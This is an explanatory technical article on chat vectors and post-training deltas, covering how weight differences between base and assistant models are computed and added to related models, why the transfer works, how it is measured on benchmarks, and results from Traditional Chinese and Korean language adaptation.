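# Chat vectors and the transfer of post-training between base models and versions

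## What a post-training delta is and how it is added to another model

A post-training delta is the difference between the weights of an assistant model and those of the base model it was made from. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a language model turns text into predictions. The delta contains one number per weight, so anyone who has both models can compute it by subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's, then add it to a third model of the same shape. If the third model is closely enough related to the first two, it begins to follow instructions without having been trained to. Researchers who adapt models to new languages call a delta taken from a chat model a chat vector.

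### Why anyone would want to skip post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues text fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Continual pretraining is the same training continued on new text. For example, in *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B, a mostly English model from Meta, on a further 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese.

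Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant trains to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the same kind of judgements, without a second model. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers also run reinforcement learning with the check as the reward. A delta taken from a finished assistant combines the changes from all these stages; *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes that it may include reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning. Subtracting the checkpoint before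 a stage from the checkpoint after it isolates that stage's changes. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) does this to obtain a "skill vector" for reinforcement learning alone.

But all this work is specific to one base model. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that new base models appear almost monthly, and that each one makes assistants built on the previous version look dated and calls for another round of post-training. Language adaptation has the same problem. *Soro* (2026), a Tajik model built on Google's Gemma 3, underwent continual pretraining on 1.9 billion tokens and then needed instruction tuning on 40,000 examples to become a chatbot.

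Forty thousand examples is a small number by the standards of the large developers. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) cite Meta's model card, which gives a figure of 10 million hand-annotated examples for Llama 3 Instruct. They also note that the instruction data for Llama, Qwen and other leading models are not public, so an outsider who adapts one of these base models cannot rerun the original recipe. Huang and colleagues could not get the RLHF data for Llama 2 Chat, so they could not build a Chinese RLHF model to compare with their own. However, the weights of both Llama 2 models were free to download, and the delta between them lets outsiders reuse the effect of the training data without having access to it.

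### The arithmetic

Write B for the base model of the source pair, P for the post-trained model made from it, and T for the target base, the different base model that is to become an assistant. Then

D = P − B

M = T + λD

where D is the delta, λ is the scaling coefficient and M is the transferred model. Most of the work on post-training sets λ to 1, and a coefficient of 1 is to be understood below unless another is given.

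A model keeps its weights in a few hundred named tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as the query matrix of a given attention layer. A script matches the tensors of the three models by name and works through them one entry at a time. Take a toy model with only two tensors, a 2 × 2 matrix W and a vector g of length 2:

| Entry | B | P | D = P − B | T | M, λ = 1 | M, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
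| W, row 1, column 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.475 |
| W, row 1, column 2 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.155 |
| W, row 2, column 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| W, row 2, column 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| g, entry 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | +0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| g, entry 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the first row, post-training raised the weight by 0.03, while continual pretraining had lowered the same weight by 0.04. The transferred model combines both changes, giving 0.49, a value found in neither of the two models being combined. In the third row, post-training changed nothing, so the weight keeps the target's value of 0.18. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion such sums, which take a trivial amount of compute compared with any training run. A script can load one tensor at a time, so it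 never has to hold three whole models in memory.

Two consequences of the formula are worth having in mind. If the target is the original base itself (T = B) and λ is 1, the result is exactly P, which makes a handy test of the script. And if T came from B by continual pretraining, then with λ = 1 the sum rearranges to

M = B + (P − B) + (T − B)

so that the operation amounts to two edits of one starting point, one from post-training and one from the new text. Neither training run took any account of the other. Nothing in the algebra promises that the two edits will get along inside a working network; that they often do calls for an explanation, and the explanation has to come from how fine-tuning moves weights.

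### What the models must have in common

The first requirement is access to the weights of both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, since the delta is the difference between them. Jindal and colleagues name this as a main limitation of the method. It rules out models available only through an interface, as well as open releases that include the chat model but not the base.

The delta's tensors must also have the same shapes as those of the model it is added to. Cao and colleagues call models "homologous" if they have the same number of layers and attention heads, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). A delta from an 8-billion-parameter model therefore can't be added to a 70-billion-parameter one.

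Matching shapes make the sum possible, but they don't ensure that the result is useful. If two networks with the same layout started from different random weights, the same matrix entry need not serve the same purpose in both, and a delta from one would be close to noise for the other. So the models also need a shared history. Jindal and colleagues limit their claim to models with the same ancestor, while Cao and colleagues also allow a target that is either continually pretrained or newly pretrained. How closely related the models must be has to be determined by experiment.

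### Vocabulary and chat template

Language adaptation most often breaks the tokenizer condition. A tokenizer built mainly on English splits text in many other languages into very short fragments, so the text takes longer to process. Developers therefore often change the vocabulary before they continue pretraining. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) distinguishes expansion, which adds new tokens to the existing vocabulary, from replacement, which swaps the whole tokenizer.

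Two tensors depend on the vocabulary, and each has one row per token. The embedding matrix converts input tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, or language-modelling head, produces the scores for the next token. (Some models use a single matrix for both.) Suppose the toy model above has a vocabulary of three tokens and its target has four. The delta for the embedding matrix is 3 × 2 and the target's matrix is 4 × 2, so they cannot be added.

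Huang and colleagues ran into this with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model built on Mistral 7B. They added the delta to all the weights except the embedding and output matrices, using a coefficient of 0.5. When the vocabulary has been expanded, another option is to add the delta to the old rows of those matrices and leave the new rows alone. This is possible with the usual expansion methods because they keep the old rows in place. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), for example, the embeddings of the original tokens stay unchanged at the moment of expansion, and only the added tokens need new starting values.

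Neither repair gives the new tokens any post-training. Their rows were trained to work with the rest of the network as it was after continual pretraining, which can take a lot of training. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens, with everything else frozen, and still having to train the full model afterwards to close the remaining gap. Adding the delta then changes the rest of the network without making a matching change to the new rows. Replacing the whole tokenizer is worse, because row 500 may now stand for a different token. If the new vocabulary happens to be the same size as the old one, the script will run without an error and add changes to the wrong tokens.

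The chat template causes a less obvious failure. A template is the fixed pattern in which an assistant receives a conversation, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how it uses extra tokens to mark where the user's text begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. These tokens differ from model to model. Post-training teaches the assistant to answer after one particular set of markers and to emit another marker when it has finished, whereas a base model learns little about them from ordinary pretraining text. Prompts to a transferred model should therefore use the template of P, the model that supplied the delta. With another template, the model may ramble or fail to stop, and a tester could easily mistake that for a failed transfer. Leaving out the embedding and output matrices, as the Breeze repair does, also discards any changes post-training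 made to the markers' rows in those matrices.

### Task arithmetic, and the names in use

The subtraction comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). The paper defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. It allowed the vector to be added to any model of the same architecture, with a scaling term chosen on held-out data. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) still starts from this definition.

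Ilharco and colleagues tried three operations on task vectors. The first was subtraction, to remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic generations from 4.8% to 0.8% with only a small loss in how well the model predicted ordinary text. The second was addition. They added the vectors for pairs of image-classification tasks, and the combined models kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. The third, analogy, is the closest to a chat vector. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data, they took the vector for sentiment on Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector from language modelling on Yelp text and one from language modelling on Amazon text. A chat vector is roughly the same idea, with chatting in place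 of sentiment classification and Chinese in place of Yelp. A small T5 model scored 88.6% on Yelp when trained on Amazon labels alone, 89.9% with the analogy, and 91.1% when trained on Yelp labels.

Ilharco's vectors mostly captured one narrow task and were added back to the base model they came from. Later vectors covered more of the model's training and were added to different models. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that task vectors transfer between tasks on one base model, while its own vectors transfer between versions of the base model. Several groups arrived at much the same formula, and each gave it a name.

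| Name | Work | Where the delta went |
|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral models adapted to Traditional Chinese; Llama 2 adapted to Korean |
| Instruction residual | Jindal and colleagues | Llama 3 after continual pretraining on recent news; also between Llama 3 and 3.1, and between Qwen 2 and 2.5 |
| Diff vector | Lin and colleagues | Other releases of Llama, OLMo and Tülu; checkpoints from a single pretraining run |
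| ParamΔ | Cao and colleagues | Newer releases, and models for special domains |

*GIFT* (2026) lists most of these together and adds RE-Adapt, a 2024 method that adds the same difference to models adapted to a domain. The terms differ slightly in meaning. A diff vector can come from any fine-tuning, including a run that teaches Turkish to an existing assistant. Lin and colleagues also name the two directions of transfer. "Recycling" adds an old delta to a newer base, and "backporting" adds a new delta to an older one.

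### Benchmarks, and the share of gain kept

IFEval is one of four tests that recur across these studies. It was introduced in Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) and measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction. It produces four scores, because the tester can count either individual instructions followed or prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and can apply each count strictly or loosely. The loose check first strips things like bold type and an opening line such as "Sure, here it is". For the same responses, GPT-4 in late 2023 scored 76.9% on the strictest measure and 85.4% on the most lenient. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. *MM-IFEval-Pro*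 (2026) lists several later tests with more varied and complex constraints, but IFEval is still the test that the main transfer papers share.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps and has a final number to check. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing, scored by exact match on the final answer. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so guessing earns 25%. Its designers meant it to measure knowledge from pretraining, and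 a good base model already does well on it, so it is a poor test of whether post-training has carried over but a decent way to detect damage to the model.

Scores are only safe to compare within one paper, between models that the same people tested in the same way. For the same public model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Lin and colleagues report 76.6 on IFEval, Cao and colleagues report 66.2, and Jindal and colleagues report between 35.3 and 53.4, depending on which of IFEval's four scores is used. The choice of score can't explain all of the difference. Another likely cause is whether the testers used the chat template.

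Even there a raw score says little about transfer, because part of it belongs to the target base. The useful standard is redone post-training, meaning post-training carried out directly on the target base, and the useful quantity is

share of gain kept = (transferred model − target base) ÷ (redone post-training − target base)

with a benchmark score in each place. When Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3.0 8B delta to the Llama 3.1 8B base, GSM8K accuracy went from 56.6 to 79.8, and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 86.5. The share kept is 23.2 ÷ 29.9, or 78%.

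The share of gain kept is a stricter measure than the ratio of raw scores, which some abstracts report. Cao and colleagues, for example, say that their 70B transferred model reaches about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MMLU that ratio is 98% (81.7 against 83.4), but the untouched base already scored 78.5, so the transferred model kept only 65% of the gain.

The measure has three weaknesses. When post-training adds little, the denominator is small and the ratio becomes unstable. On MMLU, the transferred 8B model of Lin and colleagues scored 1.7 points below its base while the official assistant scored 6.1 above it, so a small loss became a share of minus 28%. A base model can also score low for reasons unrelated to ability. In the results of Cao and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 70B base gets 1.3 on GSM8K and its 8B sibling gets 50.0. The larger model is surely not worse at arithmetic.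 It probably failed to put its answers where the scoring program looked for them, so much of the gain on that test may be formatting. Finally, when post-training is redone, it rarely follows the same recipe. Cao and colleagues suggest that their missing 5% may partly reflect the more comprehensive post-training Meta gave Llama 3.1, which would not be a flaw in the transfer.

That last problem is the main reason to keep different kinds of study apart. When the target is a base model adapted to a new language, researchers often can't compare the result with a full repeat of post-training, only with supervised fine-tuning on whatever data they could make. When the target is the next release in a model family, they compare the result with the developer's own assistant, but the developer has changed the post-training recipe between releases. Another group of studies compares the transferred model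 with the shortcut of continuing to pretrain the chat model itself. Only experiments on checkpoints from a single pretraining run hold the recipe fixed. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each of five OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on the same data, though they used only mathematics problems to save compute. Other experiments use targets that differ more from the source, study one part of the delta, such as refusals or reasoning, or add several deltas at once. Some developers have also reported using the method in models they released.

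## Why a weight change learned on one model can work on another

A delta is a list of weight changes computed for one network, and there is no obvious reason it should have the same effect on another. The usual explanation is that if the two networks are close enough together, the same change does roughly the same thing in both.

### The first-order argument

Write f(x; W) for the scores that a model with weights W gives to each possible next token after a text x. If the weights move a little, the scores move roughly in proportion. The Jacobian, J, is the table of those proportions, with one entry for each pair of a score and a weight. Adding the delta D to the target base T changes the scores by

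f(x; T + D) − f(x; T) ≈ J_T(x) D

and adding it to the original base B changes them by about J_B(x) D. Post-training arrived at D because of its effect at B, so D should do the same job at T if the two products are nearly equal on the prompts people will actually send. The Jacobians can differ a great deal in other directions. They only have to agree along D.

How far they disagree depends on the displacement between the bases, E = T − B, which for an adapted model is the change made by continual pretraining. Taking the expansion one order further gives

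(effect of D at T) − (effect of D at B) ≈ E·H·D

where H holds the second derivatives of the scores: how much the sensitivity to one weight changes when another weight moves. This cross term is the leading error in a transfer. It doubles if the target base has moved twice as far in the same direction. A smaller scaling coefficient helps less than one might hope, because it shrinks the cross term and the wanted effect by the same factor.

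The delta also has a curvature term, ½ D·H·D, but at this order it is the same at both bases, so it cancels when the two are compared. Post-training can therefore transfer even when the change is too large for the first-order formula to describe, provided the bases are close.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a cross term multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so f(x) = b·a·x, a straight line of slope ab. Suppose training that starts from a = 2, b = 3 produces the delta (0.1, 0.2), which makes the line steeper.

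| Base (a, b) | Slope before | Slope after adding (0.1, 0.2) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 2.1 × 3.2 = 6.72 | +0.72 |
| (2.5, 3) | 7.5 | 2.6 × 3.2 = 8.32 | +0.82 |
| (−2, −3) | 6 | −1.9 × −2.8 = 5.32 | −0.68 |

At the original base, the first-order formula accounts for 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.70 of the rise, and the delta's own curvature accounts for the other 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. At the related base, the delta adds 0.10 more. This is the cross term, the base's shift of 0.5 in a multiplied by the delta's change of 0.2 in b. The transfer still works, but it overshoots the original rise of 0.72 by 14%.

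The base in the last row computes the same function as the original, so no benchmark could distinguish them. Yet the delta makes its line flatter, because both of its weights are negative and raising them brings them closer to zero. The delta works well on the related base, even though that base behaves differently from the original.

Common ancestry therefore matters more than similar behaviour. To get from (2, 3) to (−2, −3), training must take *a* through zero, where the network outputs zero for every input. Training that keeps the loss low doesn't do this, so *a* stays positive in a descendant of the original base and the delta has the right sign.

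In a large network, many more sets of weights compute the same function. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists permutations of neurons and orthogonal changes of coordinates among the transformations that leave a network's function unchanged. If two neurons swap places along with all their connections, the model behaves as before, but the delta now applies each neuron's changes to the other. Some researchers therefore try to match up the neurons of models that had separate random starts before transferring a delta between them.

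Another option is to filter the delta. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a single gradient step on the target model to estimate which way each weight should move, and keeps only the delta entries with the matching sign. At (−2, −3) that rule would discard both entries, which would prevent the harm but also transfer nothing.

### Linear connectivity

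Two models are linearly connected if the weights on the straight line between them also give low loss. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines the barrier between two models as the largest deviation of the loss along the line from a straight interpolation between the losses at its ends. Connected models have comparable losses and a barrier of about zero. For example, in a model with two weights whose product is the slope of a line, (2, 3) and (−2, −3) give the same function, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which gives a useless function with slope zero. If the two models are instead (2, 3) and (2.5, 3), the halfway point has slope 6.75, which is between their slopes of 6 and 7.5.

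According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity is common when two models share the early part of their training or when one has been permuted to line up with the other. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that wide networks and long training favour it. This makes large pretrained models promising candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that two arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints will combine safely.

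Lin and colleagues say that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected. They infer this connection from which transfers succeeded among checkpoints of one OLMo 2 training run. But the connection is supposed to explain those successes, so the claim needs separate support from measurements of the loss along the straight line between the models' weights.

Even if measurements showed low loss along the line from the post-trained model P to the target T, that would not establish that the transferred model works. Since P is B + D and T is B + E, the midpoint of the line is B + ½D + ½E, and low loss there shows only that half of each change can be combined safely. The transferred model, B + D + E, applies both changes in full and lies twice as far from B. The loss may also have been measured on ordinary text, when what matters is how the model responds to a chat prompt.

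### Weight disentanglement

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defines weight disentanglement for changes D₁ and D₂ learned on two tasks whose inputs don't overlap. A model is disentangled if, with both changes added, it produces the same output as with D₁ alone on task 1 inputs, the same output as with D₂ alone on task 2 inputs, and the same output as the original model on all other inputs.

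"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" tested a simple explanation, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network is effectively linear in them and the changes add up. The test used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, fine-tuned on eight image-classification tasks. Adding all eight task vectors, the weight changes from fine-tuning on each task, raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Adding the same vectors to a linear approximation of the model gave only 57.1%, so the nonlinear part of the network contributes to task arithmetic.

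The linear version's combined model, however, retained 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, against 76.5% for the ordinary network. The linear approximation is worse at each task, but the tasks interfere less with each other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also counted how often adding one task's vector changed predictions on the other task's data. The count was low near the pretrained weights and rose once the coefficients went above 1.

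Pretraining seems to create this property. When fine-tuned from random weights, the smallest model averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors to those weights gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

For a chat vector to work, both weight changes must act on the same input and their effects must add. This condition differs slightly from strict disentanglement. Post-training data for a mostly English model and raw Chinese text are two separate sets of inputs, and a Chinese question in a chat template belongs to neither. Under strict disentanglement, the combined model would answer that question as the original base would, so the transfer would fail. The definition's localised effects would rule out unwanted spillover, but the useful part here is additivity, which is again the condition that the cross term be small.

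Later theory gives conditions for several changes to combine on one base, so it applies here to the extent that E can count as one more task vector:

- Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that under the linear approximation, two tasks are disentangled when the Jacobian on each task's inputs, multiplied by the other task's change, gives zero. They prove that this holds if the tasks rely on separate internal features. The guarantee lapses when the tasks share features, as answering questions and reading Chinese presumably do.
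- *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) drops the linear approximation and proves results for a nonlinear Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Addition works when tasks are either irrelevant to each other or aligned. But the proofs cover binary classification, which is a long way from open-ended chat.
- *Task Vector Bases* (2025) derives error bounds from a Taylor expansion and concludes that adding task vectors does little harm when fine-tuning itself brings little improvement. That suits a well-pretrained model with a light finish. It is less comforting for post-training that turns a base model which barely follows instructions into an assistant.

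### Do deltas from different bases match?

Lin and colleagues assume more than the local argument requires. They hypothesise that similar post-training on two versions of a model changes each weight by nearly the same amount. If so, the delta from the old version is a good estimate of the delta for the new one.

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, tried to show this for small patches trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts each weight change to a product of two thin matrices. They trained one patch on a model and another on its updated version. They judged the difference between the patches negligible because the patched model's weight matrices were on average 136 times as large as that difference, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. But the difference should be compared with the patches themselves, since any patch is tiny beside the full weights.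 Even two patches of equal size with nothing in common would differ by only about 1.4 times the size of either, which could also look negligible by the paper's comparison.

The behavioural results are better evidence. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, an updated Mistral 7B scored 75.1 without a patch, 85.0 with the old patch and 86.1 after fresh fine-tuning. The old patch gave about 90% of the improvement that fresh fine-tuning did, whether or not it resembled the new one.

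Cao and colleagues compared full post-training deltas by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They found that the deltas of Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct, each taken from its own base, were notably similar, and they attribute this to shared post-training data. Shared data can't be the whole explanation, because two bases with unrelated weights would give deltas in unrelated directions even if the data were identical. The similarity suggests that weights also function in much the same way in the two releases, which transfer requires.

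Deltas from unrelated post-training had a cosine similarity near zero. One example is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the model DeepSeek made by training the same base on output from its reasoning model R1. A medical fine-tune of Llama 3 gave a similar result. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had consistently larger deltas than the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Qwen models showed the same patterns.

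Cao and colleagues take the larger feed-forward deltas to mean that much of what post-training teaches is stored in the feed-forward matrices. But the deltas may be larger partly because those matrices have more weights. In Llama 3 8B, they have about four times as many weights per layer as the attention matrices, so the same average change per weight would make their delta about twice as long. Cao and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. A large change also isn't necessarily an important one.

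### What a right angle does not prove

Cao and colleagues infer from the near-zero cosines that different kinds of training occupy orthogonal subspaces of the weights. The measurement can't support this conclusion, although orthogonal subspaces would explain why changes can be added without damage.

Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.0002 for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 0.00001 for 8 billion weights. The near-zero cosines are therefore what we would expect by chance, and the informative result is the similarity between the two Llama releases.

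Two models can learn some of the same things even when the cosine between their weight changes is low. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of Qwen3 8B with the same recipe, one on the easier tasks of a benchmark and one on the harder tasks. The cosine between their weight changes was 0.06 to 0.10, which is close to zero but above the level for random adapters of the same shape, so some of the learning was shared. These were short LoRA runs, and full post-training may behave differently.

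Most importantly, changes at right angles can still interfere. In the two-weight network at (2, 3), raising b by 0.2 raises the slope by 0.4. Changing a from 2 to −2 makes the same increase in b lower the slope by 0.4, even though the two changes are orthogonal, since they affect different weights.

The angle may still be useful as a rough indicator. In *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024), merged image models improved as the cosine between their task vectors fell. McClendon cites a contrary result, in which cosine correlated only weakly with the benefit of merging and a small overall cosine coexisted with heavy overlap in the directions that mattered most. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results: the correct definition of a right angle depends on the task, and the ordinary one is correct only when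 all directions matter equally to the task.

A better test would compare the weight change's effect on outputs. *CrossMean* (2026) describes Yoshida and colleagues' indicator of interference, which multiplies a task vector by the pretrained model's Jacobian. The equivalent for a chat vector D would be to multiply it by each base model's Jacobian J on the same prompts and compare the two products. The choice of prompts would matter. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), the same merge appeared to have interference on some inputs but not others, and a twenty-fold contrast in interference vanished when prompts used the training format but remained in a chat template the models hadn't trained on. The size of the cross term may also be misleading. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) argues that a small cross term within a merged model's layers can cause the damage through its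 direction.

Cao and colleagues ran one test of additivity on behaviour. They predicted each transferred model's benchmark score by adding the gain from post-training in the source pair to the target base's score. Across more than 500 measurements for each model size, the prediction explained over 99% of the variation, and actual scores averaged about 98% of predicted ones. This is weak evidence that the cross term vanishes, because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that many crude predictions would also fit well. For the 70B transfer from Llama 3 to 3.1, the formula predicts 60.6 on API-Bank, a test of tool use, but the model scored 82.9. On MATH it predicts 38.7, but the model scored 49.8. Guessing that the transferred model will score the same as Llama 3 70B Instruct comes within 2.4 points on all twelve benchmarks.

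## Tests on models adapted to new languages

Huang and colleagues ran the first chat-vector experiments on models adapted to Traditional Chinese and Korean. Later groups have tried the method in Basque, Welsh, Swahili, Galician, Catalan, Spanish, Urdu and Cantonese. All of them are testing whether a weight delta from another developer's assistant can replace instruction data that the new language lacks.

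### Four routes to a Chinese assistant

Huang and colleagues started from the Llama 2 13B base that they had trained on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. For comparison with the chat vector, they had GPT-4 write about 80,000 Chinese prompts with responses, added some translation and summarisation examples from the news, and fine-tuned on the result. They then built assistants in four ways and tested them on the Vicuna benchmark, 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, which GPT-4 had translated into Chinese. GPT-4 also graded the replies by comparing them with its own answer to each question, which counted as a 10.

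| Route | Score, no system prompt | Score, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining + chat vector | 7.03 | 6.04 |
| Continual pretraining, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 5.50 |
| Continual pretraining, then fine-tuning + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| Llama 2 Chat, then continual pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 5.89 |

The chat vector required no instruction data, yet it scored 0.9 points higher than fine-tuning, or 0.54 points higher with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Combining the vector with fine-tuning worked best. This may be because the fine-tuning data taught the model to answer in Chinese, while the vector added Meta's preference training, which the fine-tuning did not include. The vector alone also beat the approach that started from Llama 2 Chat, by 0.57 points without a system prompt and 0.15 with one.

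The result did not fully hold on a second model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had adapted to Chinese and then fine-tuned into an assistant called Chinese-Alpaca. Fine-tuning alone scored 7.58 and the chat vector alone scored 7.07. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised its score to 7.86. So whether the vector beats fine-tuning depends on how good the fine-tuning is, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning on their own 80,000 examples may have been a fairly weak baseline.

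### Replies in the wrong language

Models with a chat vector sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. Huang and colleagues ran a language detector over the replies to the Vicuna questions and to a set of Chinese safety prompts, which test how a model handles topics such as insults and crime. With the vector added, their own Traditional Chinese model replied in Chinese to 92.5% of the Vicuna questions but to only 62.6% of the safety prompts. When a user asked it in Chinese where to get illegal drugs, it refused in English. Chinese-LLaMA did much worse:

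| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Coefficient of chat vector | Vicuna score | Vicuna replies in Chinese | Safety replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 7.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100% | 100% |

The likely cause is that Meta trained Llama 2 Chat mainly on English conversations. The delta then contains a tendency to reply in English along with the tendency to reply at all, and subtraction can't separate the two.

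Halving the chat vector's coefficient from 1 to 0.5 got both versions of the model to reply in Chinese. Without fine-tuning, the score fell from 7.07 to 4.61, presumably because half a chat vector left the base only partly able to act as an assistant. The fine-tuned version could already do that, and its score did not fall. Huang and colleagues tried only these two coefficients, so an intermediate value might have given the plain base both Chinese replies and a decent score. They leave the choice of coefficient to later research.

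The table also gives reason to doubt GPT-4's grading. The two fine-tuned models with a chat vector scored 7.86 and 7.89, although one answered a third of the questions in English and the other answered all of them in Chinese. GPT-4 was supposed to consider whether the replies used the target language. Either the English replies were good enough to offset being in the wrong language, or GPT-4 barely penalised them. A Chinese speaker who reads no English would have graded them very differently, and the 7.07 for Chinese-LLaMA with the full vector is probably too high for the same reason.

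### Korean, Mistral and other donors

Huang and colleagues added the Llama 2 vector to a 7B model that another developer had adapted to Korean, and the resulting model answered every Vicuna question in Korean rather than English. It scored 6.08, while a fine-tuned version of the same Korean base scored 4.15. This is the vector's largest lead over fine-tuning in any of the target-language tests, though someone else had again done the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had to translate the grading instructions into Korean because the English ones gave poor results.

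With half of the Mistral Instruct delta added and no fine-tuning, the Chinese model Breeze scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for its official instruct version. The same coefficient had severely degraded Chinese-LLaMA, so a coefficient that suits one pair of models evidently can't be carried over to another.

The chat vector can also come from an unofficial chat model. Vectors from Xwin and Tülu 2, assistants that other groups built on Llama 2, gave the Traditional Chinese base scores of 7.28 and 6.85, compared with 7.03 for the vector from Meta's chat model. Anyone who dislikes some feature of the official assistant can therefore take the vector from any other open chat model built on the same base.

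### Knowledge, English and memory

Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat vector damages a model's existing knowledge, using 7B models they had trained later on other data. On TMMLU+, an exam-style test in Traditional Chinese, the adapted base scored 25.91%, the fine-tuned version 27.30% and the version with the chat vector 26.93%. They interpreted these scores as evidence that the model retained its knowledge, but guessing earns 25% on the test's four-option questions, so the test could barely detect a loss from the adapted base's score.

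The English results are more informative:

| 7B model | Vicuna in English | Vicuna in Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Continual pretraining, then fine-tuning | 1.64 | 6.33 |
| Continual pretraining + chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

Fine-tuning on Chinese data cut the model's English score to 1.64, which is so low that the model may have been answering English questions in Chinese. The chat vector gave a slightly better Chinese assistant that kept most of its English. For a bilingual user, this may matter more than any of the differences in the first table. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model after adding the vector instead of before, it scored 6.49 in Chinese, no better than with the vector alone.

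The evidence on multi-turn conversation is a single example, in which a user asks the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt" and later asks for it back. Llama 2 Chat replied in English, and the version of it trained further on Chinese failed to repeat the phrase. The Chinese model with fine-tuning and the chat vector repeated it. All 80,000 fine-tuning examples were single exchanges, so this ability probably came from the vector, but one conversation can't show how reliable the ability is.

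### How far to trust the first study

With 80 questions, small differences mean little. If the scores of individual replies had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be about 0.22 for a model's average and about 0.32 for the difference between two independent averages. On this assumption, the vector's 0.9-point lead over fine-tuning on Traditional Chinese is probably real, and the Korean lead of 1.93 points certainly is. The 0.34 points gained by fine-tuning before adding the vector could easily be chance, as could the ranking of Meta, Xwin and Tülu 2 as donors. The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because the models answered the same questions, but Huang and colleagues give no margins of error.

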